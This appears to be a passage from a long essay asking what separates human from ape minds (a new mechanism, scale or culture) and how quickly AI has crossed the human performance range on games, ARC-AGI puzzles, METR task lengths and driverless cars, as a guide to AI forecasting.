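Brooks's critics were looking for a missing mechanism from the start. In his reply to Brooks, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount by reacting to what it sees. He gave the example of an insect that wanders, feeds and flees because different circuits take over in different situations. But he argued that such a creature lacks concepts. Someone with the concept "red" can recognise what apples and paint have in common, then combine that with other concepts to think about things that are not there. Kirsh thought concepts vastly multiply what a creature can do. But he was sure that chimpanzees have them and praying mantises don't, so this mechanism would separate insects from apes.

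*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) places the break between apes and humans, disagreeing with Charles Darwin, who held that human and animal minds differ only in degree. It argues that only humans can reason about relations between relations. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though nests and doghouses look nothing alike. Other animals, on this view, notice that two things look similar but never that two relationships are similar. Penn and colleagues think the same limitation prevents animals from reasoning about invisible causes, such as forces or other minds.

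Animals do pass tests that seem to require this. In one, an animal that sees the pair AA has to choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF has to choose GH over JJ. Baboons, apes and pigeons have all passed some version. Penn and colleagues object that an animal could succeed by judging how varied each display looks and picking the one that is equally varied. A standard measure of variety is entropy, which for *n* different items is:

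entropy = log₂ *n*

Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and any number of identical icons have none. An animal that relies on variety should easily tell sixteen different icons from sixteen identical ones, but find it much harder to tell two different icons from two identical ones.

Joël Fagot and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2001. They trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons, then reduced the displays to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. Only two baboons were tested, but pigeons also find displays of 16 items much easier than pairs. The same doubt applies to the bees that learned "same" and "different", since they could have succeeded with only a novelty detector.

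*Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (Bownds, 2008) reports that most of the psychologists who replied to Penn and colleagues vigorously disagreed, and that several cited dolphins and birds that handle relations flexibly. Wasserman, whose own experiments had revealed the role of variety, suggested in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) that animals might do better if they first had whatever experiences prepare children for this kind of thinking. Gardner, in a commentary printed next to Gentner and Christie's (2008) reply, objected that in nearly all the comparisons of children with chimpanzees that Penn and colleagues cited, the tester could have given the answer away, as happened with Clever Hans.

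Penn and colleagues had argued that the gap is too deep for language or culture to explain. Others accepted the gap but thought language played a larger role in it. Gentner and Christie think people are born with an unusual ability to see relations and that words for relations strengthen this ability, which makes it easier to learn more language. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asked whether the whole difference might come from symbols that people learn from each other.

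Some later findings also narrow the gap. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees seem to plan ahead, building their night nests in the direction of the tree where they will feed the next morning. Chimpanzees also look towards the place where a person wrongly believes an object is hidden before the person searches there, even though the chimpanzees know it has gone. A sceptic can answer that they have only learned the rule that people search where they last saw something. It is hard to design a test that excludes every such rule about behaviour.

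In 2023, Holyoak himself, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of a set of analogy problems without being trained specifically on them. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that its scores fell much more than people's when the problems used a made-up alphabet, so its grasp of relations was less general than ours. Still, a network with no components designed to handle symbols had acquired a good part of the supposedly missing ability by predicting human text. If relational reasoning is what separates people from apes, AI developers may not need a separate breakthrough to achieve it.

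### A small change with large effects

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that there must be some mechanism, a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee's brain, that makes it far more general. He reasons that natural selection works by adding genes, and that it could not have added very many since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people can do vastly more kinds of things than chimpanzees can. A brain that evolved to chip hand axes, make water pouches and outwit other people can also design a nuclear power station, which requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy that our ancestors never needed.

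The genetic change may well have been small, but it need not have added a new mechanism. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size and structure of the human brain mainly to growth that continues at the rapid foetal rate into early infancy. Changes in how a few regulatory genes behave were enough to cause this. A small genetic change can therefore produce a much larger brain of the same design, so the short time since the split from chimpanzees fits an explanation based on scale as well as one based on a new mechanism.

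Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet that one design learns to see, speak, run companies and pilot unfamiliar robots without modification. Researchers still cannot explain how it works.

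Byrnes thinks language models lack this core and that developers are making up for it with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. He expects such models never to be able to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. Once somebody finds the core, however, he expects progress to be extremely fast:

- **Computing power.** A single graphics card for games might be enough to train and run a human-level system.
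- **Research.** Getting from the first impressive results to an AI far better than people at nearly everything might take 0 to 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, assumes millions.
- **Date.** He guesses 5 to 25 years, but adds "who knows really".

One objection is that somebody would already have found an idea this valuable. Byrnes replies that good ideas sometimes arrive late, as wheels on suitcases did, and that when he wrote, in 2025, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. These examples support his point that people can fail to find an answer they badly want. But he also predicted that language models would help find the new design only as useful tools, much as search engines do, and AI's later results in mathematics suggest that he underestimated them.

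People learn from far less data than language models do, so the cortex is good evidence that a better learning method than today's is possible. It is weaker evidence that the method is simple, because the human genome holds about 775 megabytes, which is small compared with a trained network but enough to encode a lot of design. Byrnes also assumes that the cortex produced farming and rockets by itself, without anything people teach it, which the cultural explanation rejects.

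### Knowledge that accumulates

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people are not clever enough to survive by working things out for themselves. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who in 1861 starved in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for tens of thousands of years. The two men ate nardoo, a plant that Aboriginal people also ate, but without the careful preparation that makes it safe. The knowledge they needed had built up over many generations, and two intelligent adults couldn't reproduce it in a few months.

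Henrich's model of how knowledge accumulates, from 2004, depends on the size of the group. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount *a*, but copies vary, with a spread of *b*, and an occasional learner does better than the original. In a group of *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by:

*b* × (ln *N* + 0.577) − *a*

A larger group is more likely to include an exceptional learner, so its skills can improve even though most learners copy them badly. If *a* is nine times *b*, the group needs about 4,550 learners to avoid losing the skill. For an easier skill, where *a* is seven times *b*, it needs about 600. A group can cross this threshold by growing, without any change in its members' brains.

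Tasmania is the best-known example of a small, isolated population losing technology. Rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland over 10,000 years ago, leaving perhaps 4,000 people. Shulman told Patel that the Tasmanians lost some of their fishing techniques, and contrasted them with the much larger, connected populations of Eurasia, where technology advanced fastest. Some archaeologists dispute this and think Tasmanians gave up fishing because other food was a better use of their time. Chimpanzees also copy each other's tricks, such as fishing for termites with a stick, but they rarely teach, and a discovery can easily be lost when the few animals that know it die.

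### One test for children and apes

If culture is the main difference, young children should be about as good as apes at dealing with objects, but much better at learning from others. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They all did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The physical tasks included following a reward as the cups covering it changed places, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

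| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

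Herrmann and colleagues think children have special skills for absorbing culture, and that those skills later give them the other abilities that set humans apart. They concluded that people do not simply have greater general intelligence, since that would have helped with both kinds of task.

The social result depends heavily on one task, social learning. It had only three trials, but it made up a third of the social score and accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children's average falls to 69 per cent and the chimpanzees' rises to 49, which is still a clear gap. The tester was always a human, which may also have favoured the children, though Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made no significant difference.

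The scale explanation roughly predicts the tie on physical tasks if learning time is counted as well as neurons. The children had about three times as many neurons as the chimpanzees, but a quarter as much time to learn, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Multiplying the two, as Cannell's measure does, gives the children about three-quarters of the chimpanzees' total. But scale doesn't predict that the same children would be so far ahead on social tasks.

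The averages also hide differences that could support a new mechanism. With the stick, chimpanzees succeeded 74 per cent of the time and children 23 per cent. But children did better than chimpanzees at inferring a cause without handling anything, for example by judging from a rattle which cup held the reward (85 per cent against 61). Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might instead specialise in understanding hidden causes, such as other people's thoughts. Penn and colleagues hold a similar view.

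Results from other species suggest that brain size matters less than it seemed, or that the tests are less sensitive. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, and got results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same for ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams. If ravens, baboons and chimpanzees all score about the same, these tasks probably can't measure most of what a larger brain adds.

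Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees have had access to ours. In the 1970s, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him about 125 signs, but he never learned to combine them into real sentences. Children can create a language without being taught one. Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a new sign language with its own grammar within a few years of first being brought together in large numbers, in schools in the late 1970s. People must therefore be born with something that lets them absorb and extend culture. Researchers haven't settled whether that is a larger brain, a new mechanism or just a stronger urge to copy others. But culture best explains why so much changed in the last 12,000 years while brains stayed the same size.

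### Whether AI would make the same jump

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that humans overtook other animals abruptly but doubts that AI will do the same. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expects gradual progress because somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone builds the powerful one.

Paul Christiano's explanation for the human case, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is that evolution was not at first selecting for the ability to produce technology. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on making tools, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple improvements to those abilities could go unmade for millions of years. Once our ancestors began to benefit from these abilities, selection favoured them and the improvements came quickly. AI developers want useful abilities at every stage, so they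 can be expected to make the easy improvements early. On this view, an AI at a stage comparable to a chimpanzee's would already be doing valuable work.

Yudkowsky thinks this argument explains away the best evidence we have. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the machinery in a human brain, he says, but far less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world. No ape drives a car, even with ten times a person's accident rate, or gets even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Whatever evolution was selecting for, he argues, it found a small change that produced an enormous range of abilities, and AI researchers could find one too. He accepts that progress should look somewhat different when people are aiming for generality, but he doesn't accept that it must therefore be smooth.

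Both arguments can be right. Yudkowsky has shown that a small change can have a huge effect, and Christiano gives a good reason why evolution took so long to make that change. A commenter on Ngo's post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* notes that simple changes to chimpanzees evidently existed, and that the question for AI is whether we should expect developers to miss the equivalent ones.

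Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason to expect no similar jump in AI. A brain takes billions of learning steps during a lifetime, and before culture nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Evolution then adjusted the genes slightly, and the next animal started again. Culture ended this loss, which is why human abilities suddenly grew so much faster. AI training has no comparable loss to end, because a network's parameters store what it learns and developers keep them. A smaller jump is still possible if thousands of copies of a model learn separately at work and then pool what they learned.

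In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman proposed a way to tell the two views apart. He said that a sudden leap in AI's ability to write programs or solve problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, would favour Yudkowsky's view if it came from a single discovery rather than more computing power. Yudkowsky agreed that his view made such a leap more likely. The closest case so far came in 2024, when OpenAI trained a model to reason at length before answering. This fairly simple change greatly improved results on both kinds of problem, but other companies matched it within months, and it didn't take AI from chimpanzee-level to human-level ability in one step.

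### What each explanation means for the forecast

If scale explains the difference, the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI is short and mainly requires money. Training compute for leading models has been growing 3.6-fold a year, so a threefold increase in model size takes about ten months. If the training data has to triple as well, compute must grow ninefold, which takes about 21 months. AI also avoids the risk of early death that held animals back. Training a network for ten times as long costs roughly ten times as much, whereas for Shulman's mouse the odds of surviving that long fall by a factor of about 500. But these estimates start from a machine at the level of a chimpanzee, and no machine has yet matched a chimpanzee's whole range of behaviour.

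If a mechanism is missing, these calculations are nearly useless, because developers could multiply their computing power a thousandfold without finding it, or a small group could find it next year on existing hardware. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years is a guess about when people will have an idea, and trends in neurons or FLOP can't improve it. We could also infer little from the wait about how fast progress would be afterwards, since he expects decades of apparent failure and then very rapid success.

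If the difference is mostly culture, language models already have much of it, because developers train them on the equivalent of many libraries, which a chimpanzee could not use. This would also explain why AI became good at mathematics before housework, and it would mean that language is a much larger part of human intelligence than LeCun and Sutton think. AI still has to add to this culture without people choosing the problems and checking the results. It has begun to do so in mathematics, but in most other fields testing a new idea still means trying it in the world, which takes time however much text the model was trained on.

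## How fast machine learning closes gaps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that AI will cross the range of human ability very quickly, however long it takes to reach that range. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says that people picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He draws a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two almost touching. He places those two so close because their brains have the same parts with minor adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more in design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

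In a TED talk excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Bostrom forecasts that AI will take many years of hard work to reach a mouse's level, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and more again to reach the village idiot's. He expects it to pass the cleverest person alive "a few moments later". Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* follows Yudkowsky on this point.

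One can test the forecast on any task where people vary in ability. If it is right, machines should spend a long time below the worst people and very little time between the worst and the best.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research group founded by Katja Grace, has collected histories of this kind. For each task, the group looks for the first program to attempt it, the first to perform like a human beginner, and the first to match the best people.

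| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to best people | Dates of the second stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | 49 | 1957–2006 |
| Draughts | about 5 | 38 | 1956–1994 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 | before 1987–2017 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | 20 | 1998–2018 |
| Limit poker | over 14 (to above average) | 18 (from above average) | 1997–2015 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | over 14 | 3 | 2012–2015 |

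Only the results for photographs fit Bostrom's account. The game-playing programs spent decades inside the human range, usually much longer than they had spent below it.

Some of the dates are uncertain. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from a graph in a book by Moravec, who gave no source for it. The end date is 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 showed only that it could win a match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* calls its data somewhat unreliable. Its end date is a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with cancer. For the strategy game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) stops at a win over a strong professional, which doesn't establish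 that the program was better than everyone. The comparison also depends on how fast the program may issue commands. The poker dates come from a separate project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. None of these problems is large enough to explain the difference between 49 years and three.

A more serious limitation is that the first column doesn't measure the distance from a mouse to a beginner. Mice can't play chess. The first complete chess program played roughly as well as a human beginner because its programmers had given it the rules, the board and a method of choosing moves. The table therefore provides good evidence of how wide the human range is on these tasks, but almost no evidence of how far below that range a mouse is.

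### Why some gaps took 49 years and others three

Part of the explanation is that the human range is much wider on some tasks than on others. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference *D* between two players:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead is favored by ten to one. A beginner is rated about 800 and Kasparov's peak was 2,851, so Kasparov at his peak would be favored over a beginner by about 130,000 to one.

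The range for photographs was far narrower. In the ImageNet test, a person or program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner's level at 81 per cent, the median score of five people who took the test. The top human score, 94.9 per cent, came from someone who had practised on a few hundred pictures. The odds of a correct answer rise only about fourfold between the two scores, though the odds of naming a picture can't be compared exactly with the odds of beating an opponent. Also, nobody studies ImageNet for decades as people do chess, and machines might have taken longer to beat someone who had.

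The dates also depend on the choice of baseline. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* defines beginner level as twice the human error rate and superhuman level as half the human error rate, and puts the time between them at four years (2013 to 2017).

The method mattered too. Early chess programs worked by looking ahead, and exponential growth in computing power extended how far they could look by only one move at a time. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further by brute force takes 35 times as much computation. That is about five doublings of computing power, which take nearly eight years if computers double in power every 18 months. The best possible pruning of bad lines reduces the factor to about six, which still takes almost four years.

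That produced steady progress. The ratings of chess programs rose by 2,102 points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year, and by another 656 points between 2006 and 2020, or 47 a year. Their pace stayed the same as they reached and passed human level. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that exponentially growing complexity might one day stop AI at a limit that people also face, according to Brundage. In chess, exponentially growing complexity slowed the programs but did not stop them at human level.

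Go has far more legal moves than chess, so looking ahead helped programs less. In 1997, the best program needed a head start of 11 stones to beat an 11-year-old, according to Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). The first strong neural-network players appeared in 2014. These networks learned to judge which moves were worth considering, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, which combined them with search, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. The gap therefore took over thirty years to close, but only three of those years came after strong neural-network players appeared.

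Poker followed a similar course. The University of Alberta's Loki was already better than an average player in 1997, but top players could beat its successors by spotting patterns that the programs couldn't adapt to. A method called counterfactual regret minimisation changed this. The program plays against itself, works out after each hand how much better every alternative would have done, and shifts towards those that would have done better. By 2015, the university had used a faster version to find a strategy for two-player limit poker that no opponent could expect to beat.

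The last part of a gap can also close slowly. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018), programs that diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it.

### Whether the human range is narrow

The histories suggest that the human range is wide, at least on games. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives other evidence of a wide range, including a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, and research laboratories in which the most productive scientists produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

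AI Impacts uses harmful mutations to explain how such similar brains can differ so much in performance. Every generation acquires new ones, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people will differ in ability whether or not brains are easy to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but an engineer can't tell from this how hard the machine would be to improve. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, the same group describes and rejects the inference that because human brains are similar, their performance must fall in a narrow range. The mutation argument also limits what the group can conclude in its own favour, since we should expect wide human variation either way.

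A direct comparison with apes would be more useful, but little data is available. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum discussion, cites a 1960s experiment on learning a task. Chimpanzees needed 1,310 trials, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best human learners needed 138. The children therefore needed 5.5 times as many trials as the best learners, while the chimpanzees needed only 1.7 times as many as the children. Age and schooling may explain much of the gap between the children and the best learners, and this is one old experiment on one task.

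Alexander proposed a way to reconcile the apparent gulf between people and animals with the slow progress in chess. On his scale of "zoological IQ", which uses invented numbers, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every person is well above every chimpanzee, yet most of the scale lies within the human range. An AI project that climbs steadily and reaches the chimpanzee after five years would need another 7.5 years to reach the village idiot, 12.5 more to reach the average person and 25 more to reach Einstein. But he noted that if evolution increased intelligence that much in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, so AI might not climb steadily.

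Alexander also considered that people may be bad at chess because their brains evolved for something else, so a beginner uses very little of what the brain can do. Driving doesn't fit that explanation, since it relies on seeing and steering, and driverless cars in 2017 also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. He suggested that such machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task, like reacting quickly, and far worse at others, like coping with ice.

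If that is right, the idea of crossing the human range loses much of its meaning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that forecasts of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on ranking all intelligences along one line. A system that is better than every person at one thing and worse than every person at another has no place on that line, so it can't cross the human range on any particular date.

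Language models are a better test than a chess program because they attempt so many tasks. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate between the AI researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, Demski compares the models' writing to school levels. He places GPT-1 at roughly elementary-school level in June 2018, GPT-4 at undergraduate level in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus at graduate level a year later, a span of under six years. The labels are loose, and Demski acknowledges that GPT-4 still made elementary mistakes in arithmetic.

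Benson-Tilsen replied that these models learn from human writing, so they might well stop improving somewhere near human level. Demski agreed that the simple extrapolation therefore failed, but expected newer training methods, which reward a model for answers that a computer can check, to raise that limit. In mathematics, the results of 2026 have matched his expectation. These systems took about eight years to go from a schoolchild's level to original proofs, which is much faster than progress in chess and much slower than the few moments Bostrom described.

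### Puzzles and task lengths since 2025

Progress on recent tests has been faster than in any of the older histories. The best known are the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet, a former Google researcher, designed to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. A puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few coloured grids before and after a rule is applied. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

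ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the aim as well as achieve it. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the foundation reported that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Changing the software around the model raised its score by about 30 points, so these scores measure the whole system and not just the network.

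METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, uses a different measure. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025, this "time horizon" was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2026, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 6 to 98 hours. The 14.5-hour estimate implies that the time horizon doubled about every three months, and the bottom of the range implies that it doubled every four and a half months. METR had earlier found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

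The range was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By the end of 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

A 14-hour horizon means that the model fails half the tasks of that length, and a model's horizon for 80 per cent success is typically several times shorter. The measure applies mainly to tasks with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. When METR looked at other fields in 2025, it found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were far shorter than those for writing code.

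### Why scores seem to jump

A rise from 3 to 96 per cent in 18 months looks like a sudden breakthrough, but steady progress can produce the same pattern. Suppose the puzzles in a test vary in difficulty, with most near the middle and a few at each extreme. As a model improves at a constant rate, it first solves almost nothing, then passes most of the puzzles in quick succession, and finally struggles with the last few. Its score follows an S-shaped curve. The logistic curve is the usual choice, because it becomes a straight line when one replaces the score *p* with its log-odds:

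log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from 3 per cent (log-odds of −3.48) to 95.8 per cent (log-odds of 3.13). This is a gain of 6.6 log-odds units, at an average of 0.37 a month. At the same rate, rising from 0.01 per cent (log-odds of −9.21) to 3 per cent would have taken about 16 months.

| Month | Score on the logistic curve |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 0.01% |
| May 2024 | 0.04% |
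| November 2024 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 3% |
| November 2025 | 22% |
| May 2026 | 72% |
| November 2026 | 95.8% |

The scores showed no progress during the first 16 months. Each ARC-AGI-2 test set has 120 puzzles, so a model with a 0.3 per cent chance of solving each one would usually solve none. The same improvement that did not show in the scores in 2024 added fifty points between November 2025 and May 2026.

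Two scores are too few to show that progress was steady, and a third suggests that it wasn't. In November 2025, a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored about 45 per cent, twice the curve's value for that date. The rate was therefore about 0.55 units a month in the first six months and 0.28 in the next twelve. At these rates, the invisible climb to 3 per cent would have taken 10 to 21 months.

Tasks with many steps produce a similar effect. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time finishes 0.08 per cent of its attempts. At 90 per cent a step it finishes 12 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 82 per cent. This may also help explain METR's doublings, since halving the chance of a mistake at each step roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete.

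Some jumps are real. On the first ARC test, scores rose only from zero for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. That December, an early version of o3 scored 76 per cent, or 88 per cent with much more computing power. Even when measured in log-odds, this rise was about twice as fast as the later one on ARC-AGI-2. It coincided with a change of method, as o3 was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

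### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have taken much longer. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. The best entrant got stuck after seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year, and Google started its own project in 2009. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2020 the project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix.

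Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, the cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix, according to the motoring site Carscoops.

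Twenty-one years after vehicles first finished the desert course, driverless cars are safer than people in the cities where they operate, but they still can't drive everywhere a competent person can. Whether they have crossed the human range depends on whether we measure crashes or the places and conditions they can drive in.

The main reason for the delay is that driving requires extreme reliability. A score of 96 per cent is excellent on a puzzle test, but a car that made a serious mistake on 4 per cent of its trips would be unusable. If a car may make only one such mistake in a million miles, it has to get 99.9999 per cent of miles right. Going from 95.8 per cent to that level, a gain of about four points, would take another 29 months on a logistic curve at the average ARC-AGI-2 rate. Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's driving programme, told Patel that each extra nine of reliability takes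 about the same amount of work as the last.

Actual progress in driving was slower than the ARC rate throughout. Rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way, provide few examples to learn from, and engineers can't let a car learn by crashing. METR's 2025 comparison of fields found that the equivalent of a time horizon for Tesla's driving software had been doubling less than once a year.

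### What gets measured

The speeds above come from tasks that somebody chose to measure, and the choice affects the result.

Researchers build benchmarks to be slightly too hard for current models. A test on which models already score 95 per cent can't distinguish between them, and few people will bother to run one on which models are likely to score zero for twenty years. Most published histories of benchmark scores therefore begin just before the scores rise steeply. For example, ARC-AGI-2 appeared three months after o3's high score on the first ARC test, and ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later. If a new test replaces each old one as soon as models approach the top score, an observer will see gap after gap close within a year or two, regardless of how many tests remain before human-level AI.

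Developers also work to improve scores on well-known tests. OpenAI's training data for the o3 version that did so well on the first ARC test included three-quarters of that test's public training puzzles. This was within the rules, because the foundation provides those puzzles for training. But a skill that nobody tests or trains for may improve much more slowly, and it is hard to know how much more slowly without test results.

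Tasks tend to drop out of the record when progress on them stalls. OpenAI's robotics team taught a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in 2019, but by 2021 the company had disbanded the team, partly because robots produced too little data to learn from. A later history of AI based on OpenAI's benchmark results would show rapid improvement in language but have no data on robot hands.

Leaving out tasks that computers mastered almost immediately has the opposite effect, making the typical crossing time look longer. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that people compare themselves with computers only when both have a chance of winning. There are no contests in compiling spreadsheets, which the computer would win at once, or in charming voters, which the human would win. Computers surpassed everyone at arithmetic almost as soon as they existed, but AI Impacts acknowledges that it hasn't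 added arithmetic to its list and that most of its examples are board games.

In their debate, Benson-Tilsen asked why success on a growing list of tasks should lead us to expect success on truly novel ones. He thinks people form most of their concepts themselves, as a child forms the concept of a chair before learning the word, while language models mostly copy theirs. If so, more successes with copied concepts would be weak evidence that models can form their own. ARC-AGI-3 addresses part of this objection, because its games are new to the model and come without explanation. But a player only has to discover the aim of a small game that someone designed to be solvable, which is easier than finding a question worth asking.

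Demski replied that developers can try again whenever a model fails, so they can fix its weaknesses one at a time without first listing every ability a mind needs. Models may also take over some of this work if they become good enough at AI research. This is plausible for weaknesses that a test reveals, and progress would then be faster than in any of the histories here. But as driverless cars have shown, developers can fix a weakness quickly only if failures do little damage and are easy to recognise.

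### From speeds on tests to a gap between animals

Nobody has built a benchmark that runs from insect-level to human-level performance, so we can't use these speeds to calculate how long AI would take to get from one to the other.

The log-odds rate doesn't give a useful estimate of how far a bee is from a person. On the picture-sorting test, the bees' adjusted score was 55 per cent. If a person scored 99 per cent, the gap would be 4.4 log-odds units, and a machine improving at the ARC-AGI-2 rate would cross it in a year. On a test of essay writing, the bee's chance of success is zero, which has no finite log-odds, so the same calculation gives an infinite time. A mouse and a chimpanzee would also score zero on the essay, so the test can't show progress from one animal to the next. Growth in training compute provides a common unit, but it measures what goes into a system rather than what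 the system can do.

A test that covered the whole gap would need tasks that bees can do, others that mice can do and bees can't, and so on up to people. The average speed of progress on existing benchmarks would be a poor guide to progress on such a test, because much of what separates an insect from a dog is moving, handling things and surviving in changing surroundings. For these abilities, the twenty years of work on driverless cars and the poor state of household robots are better precedents than ARC-AGI. For reasoning and language, the recent tests are more relevant, and progress on them has been very fast.

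The width of the human range matters less to the forecast than Bostrom suggests with his "few moments", because human-level AI has to perform about as well as people in general, not beat Einstein. An average chess player has a rating of about 1,500. Programs gaining 43 points a year from 800 would reach that rating after 16 years, a third of the time they took to pass the champion.

The definition also requires human-level performance on *nearly all* cognitive tasks, so the slowest tasks will strongly influence the date. Suppose ten necessary abilities each have an 80 per cent chance of reaching human level within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that all ten do is 11 per cent. If one general method produces all ten, the chance could be close to 80 per cent. The chess and poker programs fit the independent case, because each needed its own method and did little for the next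 task. Language models are closer to the second case, since the same model writes, programs and solves puzzles, but no single model has yet mastered driving and housework too.
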